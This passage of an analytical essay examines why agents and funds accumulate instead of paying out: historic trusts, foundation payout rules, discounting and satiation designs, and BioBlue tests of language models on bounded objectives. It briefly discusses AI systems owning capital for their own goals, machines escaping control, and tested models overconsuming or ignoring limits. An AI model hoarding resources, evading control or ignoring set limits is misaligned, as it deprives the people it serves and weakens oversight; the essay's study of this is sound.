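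Carl Shulman has replied that a civilisation could care about welfare and still expand almost as fast as one that cares only about expansion. It would race at nearly full speed to the last galaxies it could reach, and only then use its resources to create happy lives. Its ships would need extra instructions, which might add a billionth to the data they carry. If that slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years.

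In an endless universe, this tiny handicap would eventually be decisive. But because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies can be reached, and the race ends before the handicap matters. The incentive to use up resources for speed also weakens as unsettled galaxies run out.

Shulman's civilisation survives by delivering no benefits until the race is over. The paying fund could also wait, and after 500 years without paying out it would still hold half of all capital, but generations of principals would have received nothing. The fund would also need to know when to start paying, and financial competition has no end point like the one the race for galaxies reaches when no more are within reach.

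The plan also requires each generation of ships to keep the original instructions. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control, but Shulman answered that self-control is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. Error-correcting codes can also make copying mistakes extremely rare. Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, is less confident. He imagines machines assigned to make paperclips, with no central authority to enforce the task. A machine that spends slightly more on copying itself and slightly less on paperclips leaves more copies, so paperclip production eventually becomes vestigial. Even with a central authority, he expects some rogue machines to escape control, as cancer cells do in a body.

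### Who would own an automated economy

Workers have so far shared in the benefits of other people's saving because the owners of capital need workers to use it. A worker with two hammers gains little from a third, so extra capital lowers the return on capital and raises wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that this would end once machines could replace labour throughout the economy. More robots could then operate more factories, the return on capital would stay high, and nearly all income would go to its owners. In the grain example, the fund would resow the workers' half of the harvest too.

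Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might then settle at a Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale where 0 is complete equality and 1 means one person receives everything. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They reach 0.95 by assuming that everyone saves the same share and earns the same return. If some people persistently save more, inequality keeps growing, as it does between the two funds.

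They expect the world's wealth to go to those who start out richest, save the most, commit themselves and their heirs to saving, and follow something close to the Kelly rule. This rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet that doubles the stake with probability 60% and otherwise loses it, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth each time. An investor who stakes 40% has a higher expected wealth, but almost certainly loses nearly everything in the long run. So this competition doesn't favour investing as aggressively as possible.

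Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) responds to the essay's claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that only a global tax on capital could then keep inequality from becoming extreme. The first claim matters more here, because wages are how people who own no capital benefit from other people's capital. Another reply, *Dos Capital*, argues that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd.

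A reader's comment on the essay challenges one such assumption, that the owners will be human. The commenter expects AI systems to end up with the capital because rapid change creates new kinds of assets, which AI systems will understand better than people do. The human share would then fall to roughly zero, however patient people were.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what a government could do if an AI system owned all the capital and spent some of it on its own goals. They treat this as a harvesting problem. If people's benefits are logarithmic and their annual discount factor is $\beta$, the government should take a share $1-\beta$ of the capital left after the AI system's own spending. With $\beta = 0.96$, this is 4% a year, whatever the AI system's goals and however fast its capital grows. The share rises to about 11% if benefits diminish more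 sharply (a curvature of 2) and capital grows at 20% before tax. A non-profit AI developer that wanted to benefit people would follow the same rule and pay out a constant 4%.

In this model, people can live well off an owner that would never choose to give them anything. But this assumes that the government can collect the tax and that the AI system cannot resist or move its capital elsewhere.

### What could stop the process

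A tax at the same rate on both funds would not stop the non-paying fund from taking over. If the government takes 2% of their assets each year, the funds grow at 2% and 3% instead of 4% and 5%, and the paying fund's share falls just as fast as before. The tax does benefit whoever receives the revenue. To hold the shares steady, the government would have to charge the larger fund an extra percentage point. Trammell and Patel similarly conclude that a flat tax on consumption would, in the limit, still leave all capital in a few hands. They recommend taxing larger fortunes at higher rates.

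Owners can avoid such a tax by investing in another country. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she puts all her new investment in the other country, it will hold twice as much of her capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. The comparison between the two funds also applies to countries. If one country harvests 4% a year for its people and an equally rich neighbour with the same return harvests nothing, the first country's share of their combined capital falls to under 2% in a century. Trammell and Patel therefore think a tax on capital would need international agreement, and expect agreement to become harder as untaxed countries pull ahead.

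Expropriation can reverse the selection if it falls mainly on non-paying funds. If governments seize 2% of non-paying funds each year and leave the paying ones alone, the non-paying group grows at about 3% and the paying group at 4%, so the paying group eventually holds most of the wealth. This requires a government strong enough to seize the funds and willing to spend what it seizes, since a state that reinvested everything would itself be a non-paying fund. Wars and spendthrift heirs have broken up many past fortunes. Trammell and Patel warn that advanced AI could make such shocks rarer, and that robotic armies could make revolts easier to suppress.

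The two funds could also agree that each will pay out 1%, which would keep their shares equal for ever. The agreement would have to bind newcomers too, because an outsider that started with 1% of all capital and paid out nothing would own half of it after about 460 years. In Hanson (2008), the behaviour of future colonists likewise depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Trammell and Patel see some hope in AI systems that could monitor an agreement closely and credibly commit to punishing anyone who broke it.

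Agents that deliver benefits need no outside protection if delivering makes their resources grow faster. If the paying fund's record attracts new contributions worth 1.5% of its assets each year, it grows at 5.5% and overtakes the fund that pays nothing. Principals therefore change which agents the competition favours when they can see what each agent delivers and can move their money. Something similar can happen in biology, where parents have to feed their children as well as accumulate food. *Natural selection and saving* describes a model in which evolution leads people to save at the golden-rule rate and no more.

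This protects only payments that earn back at least what they cost. A fund may gain from spending 1% a year on training its own future workers, but it gains nothing from spending the same amount on people who are dying, or who live where it will never do business, unless contributors reward it for doing so.

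## Trusts and foundations that accumulate instead of paying out

Those calculations assume that a fund that reinvests everything has no legal costs and faces no challenges from relatives. Real trusts have faced both, and the one that alarmed people most ended up with less money than it started with.

### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson was a London merchant and banker from a Genevan family, and part of his money came from loans to slave plantations in the Caribbean. When he died in 1797, his family put his fortune at nearly £1 million, but *Slavery Connections of Brodsworth Hall (1600-c.1830)* (Seymour and Haggerty, 2010) gives £700,000 as a more realistic figure. He left his widow £2,140 a year, each daughter £12,000, and each son enough to bring his total, including earlier gifts, to £23,000.

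The rest, about £600,000, went into a trust, whose terms appear in the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010). The trustees had to reinvest all the income in land until all nine of the sons and grandsons who were alive or in the womb at Thellusson's death had died. The fund would then go to the eldest male-line descendant of each of his three sons, so nobody alive when he died could receive a share.

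The family went to court nine months later. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, called the will "so unkind and so illiberal" but upheld it in 1799, and the House of Lords upheld it again in 1805. One forecast was that the fund would exceed £19 million after seventy years at 5% interest. Sitkoff (2005) reports other forecasts as high as £38.4 million in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*.

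Loughborough then took a bill to Parliament, which passed it in July 1800. Under the Accumulations Act, a giver could direct trustees to accumulate income only during the giver's life, for 21 years after the giver's death, or during the childhood of certain people. Those children had to be alive or in the womb when the giver died, or be people who would have been entitled to the income if they were adults. After that, the income went to whoever would have received it without the direction. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's will.

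Thellusson's last surviving grandson died in 1856. In 1859 the estate was worth little more than £500,000, whereas £600,000 growing at 5% for 59 years would have reached £10.7 million. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, legal and management costs had come to £178,827 by 1833, or about £5,000 a year, on an estate with an income of about £25,000. One MP said the family had fallen into poverty while its wealth was supposedly accumulating.

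Costs on that scale took only about a fifth of the income, so they can't explain the whole shortfall. Sitkoff adds that the law encouraged trustees to buy safe, low-yielding assets, and Thellusson's trust didn't earn the same return as everyone else. A trust that does earn that return and pays out less will gain on them, as the comparison between the two funds showed. Sitkoff therefore goes too far when he argues that a trust can build up a disproportionate share of wealth only if it outperforms all other investments, which he considers nearly impossible.

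England's Law Commission recommended repealing the limits on accumulation in 1998, and Parliament adopted its proposals, with minor changes, in the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*.

### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin set fixed dates for his trusts to pay out. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent at 5% to young married tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship. He expected each fund to grow to £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century. He expected each fund to reach £4,061,000 by the end of that second century, when the city and its state would divide the money and spend it as they liked.

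Boston's fund kept fairly close to the forecast at first. According to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960), the city received $4,444 in 1791 and had $431,396 by January 1894. That is growth of about 4.6% a year. The lending did much worse, with less than 6% of the fund on loan to tradesmen by 1836 and less than 1% by 1866. The last such loan was made in 1886. The court attributed this to a shortage of guarantors, a changing economy and the decline of apprenticeship. Yenawine (1995) argues in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* that the managers in both cities were to blame because they undervalued the purpose of the loans.

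The first payout was due in July 1891. A lawsuit by Franklin's heirs delayed it, according to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, and about $329,300 went to the city treasurer in January 1894. The money stayed with the treasurer during a dispute over who had authority to manage it. The technical school it paid for opened in September 1908, seventeen years after the payout was due. Franklin's will set a date for the payout but no deadline for the city to use the money.

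In the trust's second century, people tried to spend the money early. The state legislature passed a law in 1958 to end the trust and give everything to the school, which needed funds. The court blocked this in 1960. It held that Franklin had also meant to make a gift to the people of 1991, and that this purpose was still valid even though the loans had stopped. A second attempt, in favour of Boston University, failed in the 1970s. The legal dispute was still going on when the term ended on 30 June 1991. In *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts gave the city and the state the right to distribute $4,646,613.

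During the wait from 1959, the fund grew from $1,578,098 to roughly three times that amount, but US consumer prices more than quadrupled, so it lost over a third of its purchasing power. The school may have got the money anyway. According to a note added to a copy of Nealon's (1993) *Boston Globe* report, the legislature passed a new law in the school's favour after the ruling.

Philadelphia's fund had reached only about $2 million by 1990, and the city's share was about $520,000. Officials first planned to spend that share on festivals featuring Aretha Franklin and Ben Vereen, chosen for their names, according to the local news site Billy Penn (2023). After a public outcry, the city funded scholarships for young people learning a trade, which was close to what Franklin had wanted in 1789. The science museum named after him received $850,000, according to The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin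 Franklin’s Donor Story*. Yenawine puts the combined value of the two funds at $6.5 million in 1991, compared with a forecast of $36 million.

The dates did lead to payments. But in Boston, which has the fullest record, nobody was trying to delay payment during the trust's second century, and the date mainly prevented an earlier payment.

### The 5% rule

Franklin's trusts had two payment dates in two centuries, while American private foundations have one every year. A private foundation typically holds money from a single donor or family, and the donor gets a tax deduction as soon as they contribute, even if no charity receives any of the money for decades.

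Congress first tried to deal with this in 1950 by banning "unreasonable" accumulations of income. According to Gary (2019), in *Private Foundations and Spending Rules*, the ban failed because nobody could say what was unreasonable, and because the definition of income left out capital gains, so a foundation could hold assets that rose in value without accumulating income. A 1962 survey found that only about a quarter of foundations distributed as much as they earned. In 1965 the Treasury reported complaints of "undue delay in the transmission of the benefits" and recommended a minimum payout based on the value of a foundation's assets, which would then have been 3 to 3.5% a year.

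The Tax Reform Act of 1969 set the minimum payout at 6%, or the foundation's income if that was higher. Congress also considered a proposal to close every foundation after 25 years. The Treasury raised the rate to 6.75% for 1976, foundations protested that they couldn't sustain it, and Congress fixed the rate at 5% that year. In 1981 Congress dropped the income test, which had given foundations a reason to keep their income low.

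The rule applies to investments, so a foundation leaves out assets such as its offices. It has until the end of the following year to pay, and owes a 30% tax on any shortfall. Grants to public charities count as distributions, and so do the reasonable costs of making grants. A foundation with $100 million invested and $500,000 of such costs therefore has to give away only about $4.5 million. A foundation may also count money set aside for a project that requires several years of saving, such as a building. A grant to another private foundation counts only if the recipient passes the money on by the end of the next year, which stops two foundations from meeting the rule by paying each other. A donor who doesn't need the income tax deduction can avoid these requirements by setting up a social welfare organisation, which has no minimum payout.

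Critics suspect that foundations now treat the 5% minimum as a maximum. Gary cites a payout of 5.4% in 2001 for the typical foundation with more than $100 million. Large foundations therefore stay close to the minimum, but the rule may have raised payouts at foundations that would otherwise have paid 3%, or lowered them at foundations that would have paid 8%. The 1962 survey makes an increase more likely for at least some foundations. In a 1989 study, only 7% of foundations said that they used the required rate to set their payout, while 40% said that they distributed their investment income.

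There is better evidence that a legal upper limit can reduce payouts. A model law from 2006 let states presume that a charity was being imprudent if it spent more than 7% of its endowment in a year. The law professor Brian Galle found that charities in states that adopted this presumption were 30% less likely to pay out more than 5%, so it seems to have discouraged even payouts well below 7%. It is still unclear whether the 5% minimum also discourages higher payouts, because no one knows what the same foundations would have paid without it.

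### After the donor dies

Galle has also studied who benefits when foundations hold on to their money. In *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (Galle, 2021), he combined data on donors with a large archive of foundations' tax returns and compared foundations before and after the death of their last living donor. After the death, the ratio of administrative costs to grants rose by about 12%, and the share of assets paid out fell by about 7%. With a fall of that size, a foundation that had been paying out 6% of its assets would pay out about 5.6%.

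Galle reads this as cause and effect because the timing of a death is close to random. In his view, managers run the foundation for their own comfort and security once nobody is watching. Economists call these losses agency costs. He argues that the law makes them worse by encouraging foundations to last forever, and he would keep or raise the required payout.

The estimate is more convincing than a comparison between old and young foundations would be, since those differ in many other ways. But a donor's death could also bring a large bequest, which would lower the payout rate by enlarging the assets, regardless of any change in supervision. A drop from 6% to 5.6% is a real loss to the people a foundation serves, but it is far too small to explain why foundations pay out 5% or 6% and not 20%. Donors chose most of the delay in paying out themselves or left their managers free to choose it.

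Brody (1997), in *Charitable Endowments and the Democratization of Dynasty*, argues that managers determine how much charities save, perhaps more than donors do. Charities could legally spend many of the funds they call endowments. But she doubts that forcing them to spend would help, because the money might be wasted.

### The case for waiting

A common defence of low payouts compares two endowments of equal size, one spending 5% a year and the other 3.5%. In a calculation by Alexander Wolf that Gary reports, the 3.5% endowment is spending more per year after 24 years and has spent more in total after 39. The arithmetic is right, but an even lower rate would eventually overtake 3.5% in the same way. Recipients might also have earned the same return themselves if they had received the money sooner. Discounted at that return, the 5% endowment's spending by year 39 equals 86% of its starting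 value, compared with 75% for the 3.5% endowment, whose total never catches up.

Satchell and Thorp (2008), in *Scenario analysis with recursive utility*, make a better case for low payouts. They model a perpetual charity that tolerates investment risk but wants steady payments, two preferences that simpler models tie together. With plausible figures, the best payout is between 1% and 3% of wealth a year, so a legal minimum can force a charity to pay too much too soon. However, the model measures welfare by the charity's own preferences, so it favours steady payments if the trustees want them, even when the people they serve are in urgent need.

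Philip Trammell's model of patient philanthropy gives some donors a reason to wait. In the model, several givers support the same cause but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest version, only the impatient givers spend at first, and the patient ones later take over all the spending. Because the impatient givers are already funding the present, a patient giver does more good by saving for the years the others neglect.

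Suppose the 100-unit fund shares a cause with other givers who hold 900 units. Everyone earns 5%, benefits are logarithmic, and the fund's discount rate is 1%. If it were the only giver, it would pay out 1% a year from the start. But the others discount at 6%, so they pay out 6% of their money each year, and their spending starts at 54 units and shrinks by 1% a year. While the fund waits, the good that its money can do, after discounting, changes each year by

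$$r - \rho - h - g,$$

where $r$ is the return, $\rho$ the fund's discount rate, $h$ the yearly rate of loss and $g$ the growth rate of other givers' spending. With no losses this is 5 − 1 − 0 + 1, or 5% a year. If the others don't react to its plans, the fund should pay nothing for about 63 years, by which time a unit held since the start does about 24 times as much good as it would have done on the first day. The fund then starts to pay, so this is a long wait but one with an end.

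Less patient givers may well react when another giver saves for the future. In Trammell's model they have a first-mover advantage, because they can spend even faster if they know that someone else will provide for later needs.

The argument also depends heavily on $h$ and $g$. One source of loss is expropriation, and Brody remarks that Henry VIII's dissolution of the monasteries still frightens charity managers. A 2% yearly chance of losing everything would bring the fund's first payment forward from year 63 to about year 37. A steady drain of 2% a year in costs would instead delay it to about year 93, because a fund that grows more slowly has less to add and has to wait for the others to fade further. So a principal can't assume that every kind of loss will make a patient agent pay out sooner.

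There is no reason to wait once a fund loses 5% a year, either because it grows more slowly than forecast or because its money drifts from its original purpose. Thellusson's trust fell short of its forecast growth by slightly more than that. Boston's fund fell short by only about half a point a year in its first century, but the share on loan to tradesmen fell from nearly all to under 6% in 45 years, a decline of about 6% a year. A giver who cared only about those tradesmen should therefore have spent the money at once.

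Opportunities can also run out because other givers fund them. If new givers keep arriving and spending on the cause grows by 4% a year, the gain from waiting is 5 − 1 − 4 = 0, even if the fund loses no money. Trammell's argument is therefore strongest for causes that other givers are likely to abandon, and weak for causes such as a curable disease, where growing wealth may solve the problem before the patient fund starts paying out.

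### What depended on trustees and courts

Some of these results come from arithmetic and would hold for any agent with the same instructions, but others depended on the people involved. Thellusson's trust stayed small partly because trustees, lawyers and a slow court all took money from it, and because, as one MP said in 1833, the family was involved in every purchase of land. An automated trustee with low costs and no relatives to consult would not have been limited in these ways, and the £19 million forecast, which became a joke, would have been a more reasonable fear.

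The change Galle found after a donor's death also depends on managers who want comfortable, secure jobs and on a supervisor who can die. Software draws no salary, but its payout could still fall when supervision ended if it had been paying more than its objective required only because someone was watching.

Deadlines and payout rules need somebody to enforce them. The people a charity serves usually can't, and in the United States, Brody notes, donors traditionally can't either, because only the state's attorney general may sue over the terms of a gift. Judges also have wide discretion. The Massachusetts court held Boston to Franklin's date long after the loans had stopped. In 1964 a Pennsylvania court considered a will that set aside about $50,000 for Masonic homes but required much of the income to accumulate for 400 years, until the fund reached almost $15 million, which is growth of only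 1.4% a year. The court declined to put a distant gift ahead of "immediate social needs" and released the income to the homes straight away.

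## Discounting, satiation and fixed end dates as objectives

A designer who can't rely on a court to step in can change the agent's objective so that delivering on time scores best. The obvious changes are to discount later benefits, cap benefits, or count nothing after a fixed date. Each can be tested on the 100-unit fund growing at 5% a year, with the agent handing over the whole fund once.

### A benefit with a ceiling

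Suppose that delivering $W$ units has a benefit of $1 - 100/W$. Then 200 units are worth 0.5, 1,000 units are worth 0.9, and no amount is worth 1. This would fit a principal who needs to make a single purchase at an unknown price. If the price is certain to be above 100 units, and exceeds $W$ with probability $100/W$, the benefit is the probability that she can afford the purchase.

After $T$ years the fund holds $100e^{rT}$ units, where $r$ is its growth rate. With a discount rate $\rho$, the value of delivering then is

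$$V(T) = e^{-\rho T}\left(1 - e^{-rT}\right).$$

By Tannira and Bettencourt's rule, the agent should wait until the benefit's own growth rate has fallen to the discount rate. That growth rate is $r/(e^{rT}-1)$, which is 7.7% a year after ten years, 2.9% after twenty and 0.03% after a hundred. Setting it equal to $\rho$ gives the best date:

$$T = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(1 + \frac{r}{\rho}\right).$$

| Discount rate | Delivery year | Units delivered | Benefit | Weight of a benefit 100 years away |
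|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12 | 183 | 0.45 | 0.2% |
| 3% | 20 | 267 | 0.63 | 5% |
| 1% | 36 | 600 | 0.83 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 79 | 5,100 | 0.98 | 90% |
| 0 | never | – | – | 100% |

The bottom row shows the bounded button again. A ceiling on benefits doesn't by itself make the agent deliver, because without discounting another year of waiting always adds a little. A 3% discount rate alone doesn't make it deliver either if benefits are proportional to the money. The agent does deliver when a ceiling is combined with any discount rate above zero. Cutting that rate tenfold delays delivery by at most about 46 years.

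It is more sensitive to the sum that counts as no benefit, which a designer might set without much thought. The formula assigns no benefit to the original 100 units, so even the agent with a 6% discount rate waits twelve years, although it would deliver at once if the benefit were proportional to the sum delivered. If the benefit were $1 - 50/W$, the dates in the table would come about 14 years earlier, and the 6% agent would deliver today.

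How much later people lose depends on whether the ceiling reflects a real limit on how much money can benefit people. An agent with a 1% discount rate delivers 600 units in year 36, when it could have delivered 5,100 in year 79. If the limit is real, the larger sum would have been only 18% more beneficial. If the designer added the ceiling just to make the agent stop, people in year 79 lose eight and a half times the amount delivered in year 36, and that loss barely affects the objective's value.

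### Satiation within reach

The result is different if the fund can reach the ceiling. Suppose the benefit is proportional to the sum delivered up to 1,000 units, and anything above that adds nothing. The fund reaches 1,000 units in year 46, and an agent that doesn't discount will wait until then. After that, as with the button that always delivers 1 unit, timing doesn't affect the score, so delivering in year 46 scores the same as delivering in year 4,600.

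Any discount rate above zero and below 5% breaks the tie and leads the agent to deliver in year 46, because the benefit grows at 5% a year until then and not at all afterwards. Even a rate of 0.01% is enough, and it leaves a benefit a century away with 99% of its weight. Of the designs considered here, this one disadvantages later beneficiaries the least, provided that 1,000 units are enough. Anyone who needs more loses out, because the agent treats 10,000 units in year 92 as no better than 1,000 in year 46.

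The agent also has to know how much is enough. The principal who wants a single purchase is fully satisfied once she can afford it, so her satiation level is a definite sum. But the agent doesn't know the price, and each further year of growth makes it a little more likely that the fund will cover it. Her expected satisfaction therefore keeps rising toward its maximum without reaching it, and an agent that doesn't discount never delivers.

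Designers could instead count excess as a failure. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta point out in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that living things have to keep many quantities within a range, and that too much of a quantity harms the purpose it served. If the agent must hand over the whole fund, and the benefit falls once the sum passes 1,000 units, the agent delivers in year 46 without any discounting. But if it may hand over 1,000 units and keep the rest, it can hit the target in any later year, so it is again indifferent to when it delivers.

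### Discounting for hazards

The economist Irving Fisher held that an uncertain lifespan makes people impatient. Menahem Yaari formalized this idea in 1965, and in his model the mortality rate is added to the discount rate, as *Optimal retirement consumption with a stochastic force of mortality* (2012) recounts. Ramsey's moral objection doesn't apply to this kind of discounting, which gives a later benefit less weight only because it may never arrive.

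The delivery-date formula works unchanged with a hazard rate in place of $\rho$. An agent that faces a 1% yearly chance of losing the fund and has no other reason to discount delivers in year 36 if the fund survives that long (a 70% chance). Learning agents can make the same adjustment at each step. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) multiplies the discount factor $\gamma$ by the chance of surviving each step, $1-p$. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the effective factor is 0.9801, and a reward of 1 per step is worth about 50 in total instead of 100.

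*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out that using a single fixed discount factor amounts to knowing the hazard exactly. When benefits were proportional to the money, uncertainty about the hazard alone made the agent wait forever. The ceiling removes most of this danger. If the agent spreads its belief over possible hazards in the same way as before, but with an average of 1%, it delivers in year 42 instead of year 36.

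*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* argues that charitable donors probably shouldn't give future people less moral weight, but should discount for extinction, expropriation, changes in the opportunities to do good, and value drift (the chance that whoever later controls the money will have different values). If a donor estimates these factors correctly, later beneficiaries have no grounds to complain of unequal treatment, but they can still lose from a wrong estimate. An agent that believes the hazard is 1% when it is really 0.1% delivers too early and loses 11% of the value it could have achieved. The opposite mistake loses 23%, so an agent that has to guess should probably guess high.

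An agent that discounted only for real hazards would be far more patient than most of the people it served. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, discount rates based on mortality alone would be ten to a hundred times lower than those that experimenters observe in people and animals. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted by about 33% a year on average. An agent that discounted at that rate would deliver in about three years.

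#### Whose survival counts

Growiec and Prettner also show how much depends on who the principal is. They assume a constant yearly death rate $m$ for each person and a constant extinction risk $M$ for everyone, with no other reason to discount. A selfish individual then has a discount rate of about $m + M$, since it makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everybody else. For a family that cares equally about all its future members, births replace deaths, and with a birth rate $b$ the discount rate is about

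$$m + M - b.$$

Suppose the death rate and the birth rate are both 2% and the extinction risk is 0.1%. An agent acting for one person discounts at 2.1% and delivers the fund in year 24. If it acts for her family, it discounts at 0.1% and delivers in year 79, when she is probably dead. If the birth rate exceeds the death rate by more than the extinction risk, the family's discount rate is negative and the agent never delivers.

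#### Safer agents wait longer

An agent can often reduce its risk of losing the fund by keeping backups, spreading its investments or hiring better lawyers. If it cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, its best delivery date moves from year 36 to year 79. The agent waits longer even though its attitude to the principal hasn't changed, because the risk of loss was its only reason to hurry.

Models of human saving have the same feature. In *Habit Formation, Labor Supply, and the Dynamics of Retirement and Annuitization* (2026), a 60-year-old who is most likely to die around 80 plans far more patiently than one who is most likely to die around 60. In *Consumption, Investment, and Healthcare with Aging* (2019), households can buy healthcare that slows the rise in their mortality. Households with access to this healthcare consume a smaller share of their wealth than households without it at the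 same current mortality rate.

The principal may be better off despite the extra wait. The chance that the fund survives until delivery rises from 70% to 92%, and the expected benefit rises from 0.58 to 0.91. But this expected benefit assumes that she will be alive to receive it, and the agent's precautions protect only the fund. If she has a 2% yearly chance of dying and the agent accounts for it, eliminating a 1% hazard to the fund only delays delivery from year 20 to year 25, because the agent still discounts later benefits for her risk of death, however secure the fund is.

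Without that floor, an agent that keeps making the fund safer can again end up waiting for ever. Suppose the hazard to the fund starts at 1% a year. If the agent halves the hazard every twenty years, the best delivery date is about year 105. If it does so every ten years, there is no best date, because the hazard falls faster than the remaining gain from waiting, which shrinks by about 5% a year, so waiting is always worth the risk. The principal then never receives the fund, even though it has an 87% chance of surviving for ever.

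Becoming safer can also increase an agent's incentive to invest in further safety. Growiec and Prettner call it a paradox that a greater risk of extinction gives people less incentive to prevent it, because the risk makes them care less about the future. Similarly, in the fund, cutting the hazard from 4% to 3.5% raises the expected benefit by about 0.03, while cutting it from 1% to 0.5% raises it by about 0.13. An agent in constant danger therefore has little reason to invest in safety and delivers early, while one that is already fairly safe has a strong reason to become safer and deliver even later.

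### A fixed end date

An objective with a fixed end date can count everyone equally until that date, but it ignores everyone after it. If the agent delivers only once and doesn't discount, a ceiling on the benefit doesn't stop it from waiting until the last day. For example, if the fund must close in year 100, the agent could deliver a benefit of 0.95 in year 60, but it waits another forty years to deliver 0.99.

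Delivery comes much earlier if the objective counts the years for which the principal has the benefit. Suppose that, once delivered, $W$ units provide a benefit of $1 - 100/W$ in every year until the end date $H$. The total is

$$(H - T)\left(1 - e^{-rT}\right),$$

so waiting now uses up years of benefit. With an end date in year 100, the agent delivers in year 30. It delivers in year 77 if the end date is in year 1,000, and in year 124 if it is in year 10,000. The designer still has to pick the end date, but a bad choice does less damage.

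#### The turnpike

Economists and engineers have found that the best long plan with an end date very often heads for a steady state, stays close to it for most of the time, and leaves it only near the end. This is called the turnpike property, after an American word for a toll road. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, trace the name to a 1958 book by Robert Dorfman and his co-authors, who compared such a plan to a long car journey. If the destination is far enough away, "it will always pay to get on to the turnpike", even if that means a small detour at either end.

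Faulwasser and Grüne give the example of a fishery in which the fish density can reach 5 and the fishing rate can range from 0 to 5. The best steady state has a density of 2.75 and a fishing rate of 2.25. Starting from a density of 0.5, the manager catches nothing until the density reaches 2.75, then fishes at the steady rate. Near the end, the manager fishes at the maximum rate because fish left in the water have no value in the objective. With these numbers, this lasts about 0.23 time units and reduces the density to about 1.7, however long the plan is.

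Lengthening the plan only adds time in the middle. According to *The turnpike property in nonlinear optimal control* (2019), the starting and final conditions matter only in "thin layers" at the two ends. This is good for the people who eat the fish, since they are fed throughout the middle, but it doesn't help in the case of the fund. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) notes that the turnpike in the original economic theory was the path of fastest steady growth. An agent on such a path only invests, so the principal receives benefits only in the last thin layer, if at all.

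Engineers often have a controller make a long plan, carry out only its first step, and then plan again with a new end date equally far ahead. This helps in the fishery, because the manager never reaches the final burst of overfishing. But a fund manager who plans this way never delivers the benefits, for the same reason as the learning agent with a sliding window.

#### What leftovers are worth

The last layer depends on how the objective values what the agent still holds on the end date. Suppose the fund must close in year 20, when it holds 272 units, and the agent may now deliver any part of it. Delivering $W$ units gives a benefit of $1 - 100/W$, and delivering nothing gives zero.

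| Value of each unit left over | Delivered | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 | 0 |
| 1/500 | 224 | 48 |
| 1/300 | 0 | 272 |

When the objective has a fixed end date, a small change in how it values leftover money decides whether the principal gets most of the money or none of it. If leftover money counts for nothing, the agent leaves nothing for the people who live after year 20. An agent that values it too highly fully meets its objective by ending with a full fund and paying out nothing.

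In principle, the right value for a leftover unit is the good it will do later. But to calculate it, the designer has to decide how much later benefits count and when the later agent will deliver them, which is the problem the end date was supposed to avoid. If the objective has no discounting and no ceiling, a leftover unit may have unlimited value, in which case the agent should deliver nothing on the end date.

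### Whether language models keep to limits

All of this assumes the agent pursues the objective it is given. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models pursue an objective that includes limits. They ran two small models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, through ten trials of 100 steps on several simple tasks. At every step, the model saw the current numbers, its latest rewards and the full history, then chose how much to harvest or consume.

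In one task, models harvested potatoes from a stock that regrew faster the more they left in the ground, up to a maximum. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini rightly let the stock fill up at first, but then took too little. In one run it cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 potatoes, and was still doing so at step 100 with the stock at its maximum of 20. The stock was full again by the next step even after a harvest of 4, so the model could have taken 4 every time. This is the result closest to an agent that keeps its resources and delivers less than it could, though Pihlakas and Kuriakose attribute it to the model copying its own earlier actions, not to a preference for saving.

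Both models mostly succeeded at keeping one quantity near a target of 100, despite random disturbances. They did much worse with two independent quantities. In one run, GPT-4o mini balanced both at first, then consumed more and more of the second, up to 325 units in a single step. The second quantity ended 10,978 above its target, although the rewards shown to the model penalised overshoots beyond a set margin. A further task gave diminishing rewards for each of two goals and let the model divide up to 10 units between them at each step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put everything into the first goal and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint that balance was beneficial improved performance, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

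These examples don't show how often the failures happen, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose them as illustrations and report no overall rates. In their post on the work, Pihlakas and colleagues defend reading individual runs because the failures start at different steps and affect different goals, so an average can look balanced when no single run was. They also say that a model that has gone wrong usually doesn't recover. The model's early success makes misunderstanding an unlikely explanation. A later abstract of *BioBlue* suggests that models increasingly continue the pattern of their recent actions instead of following the instructions, but leaves open why this happens only with several goals. This is troubling for designers because the objective already included satiation, and the model acted on it for dozens of steps before ignoring it.

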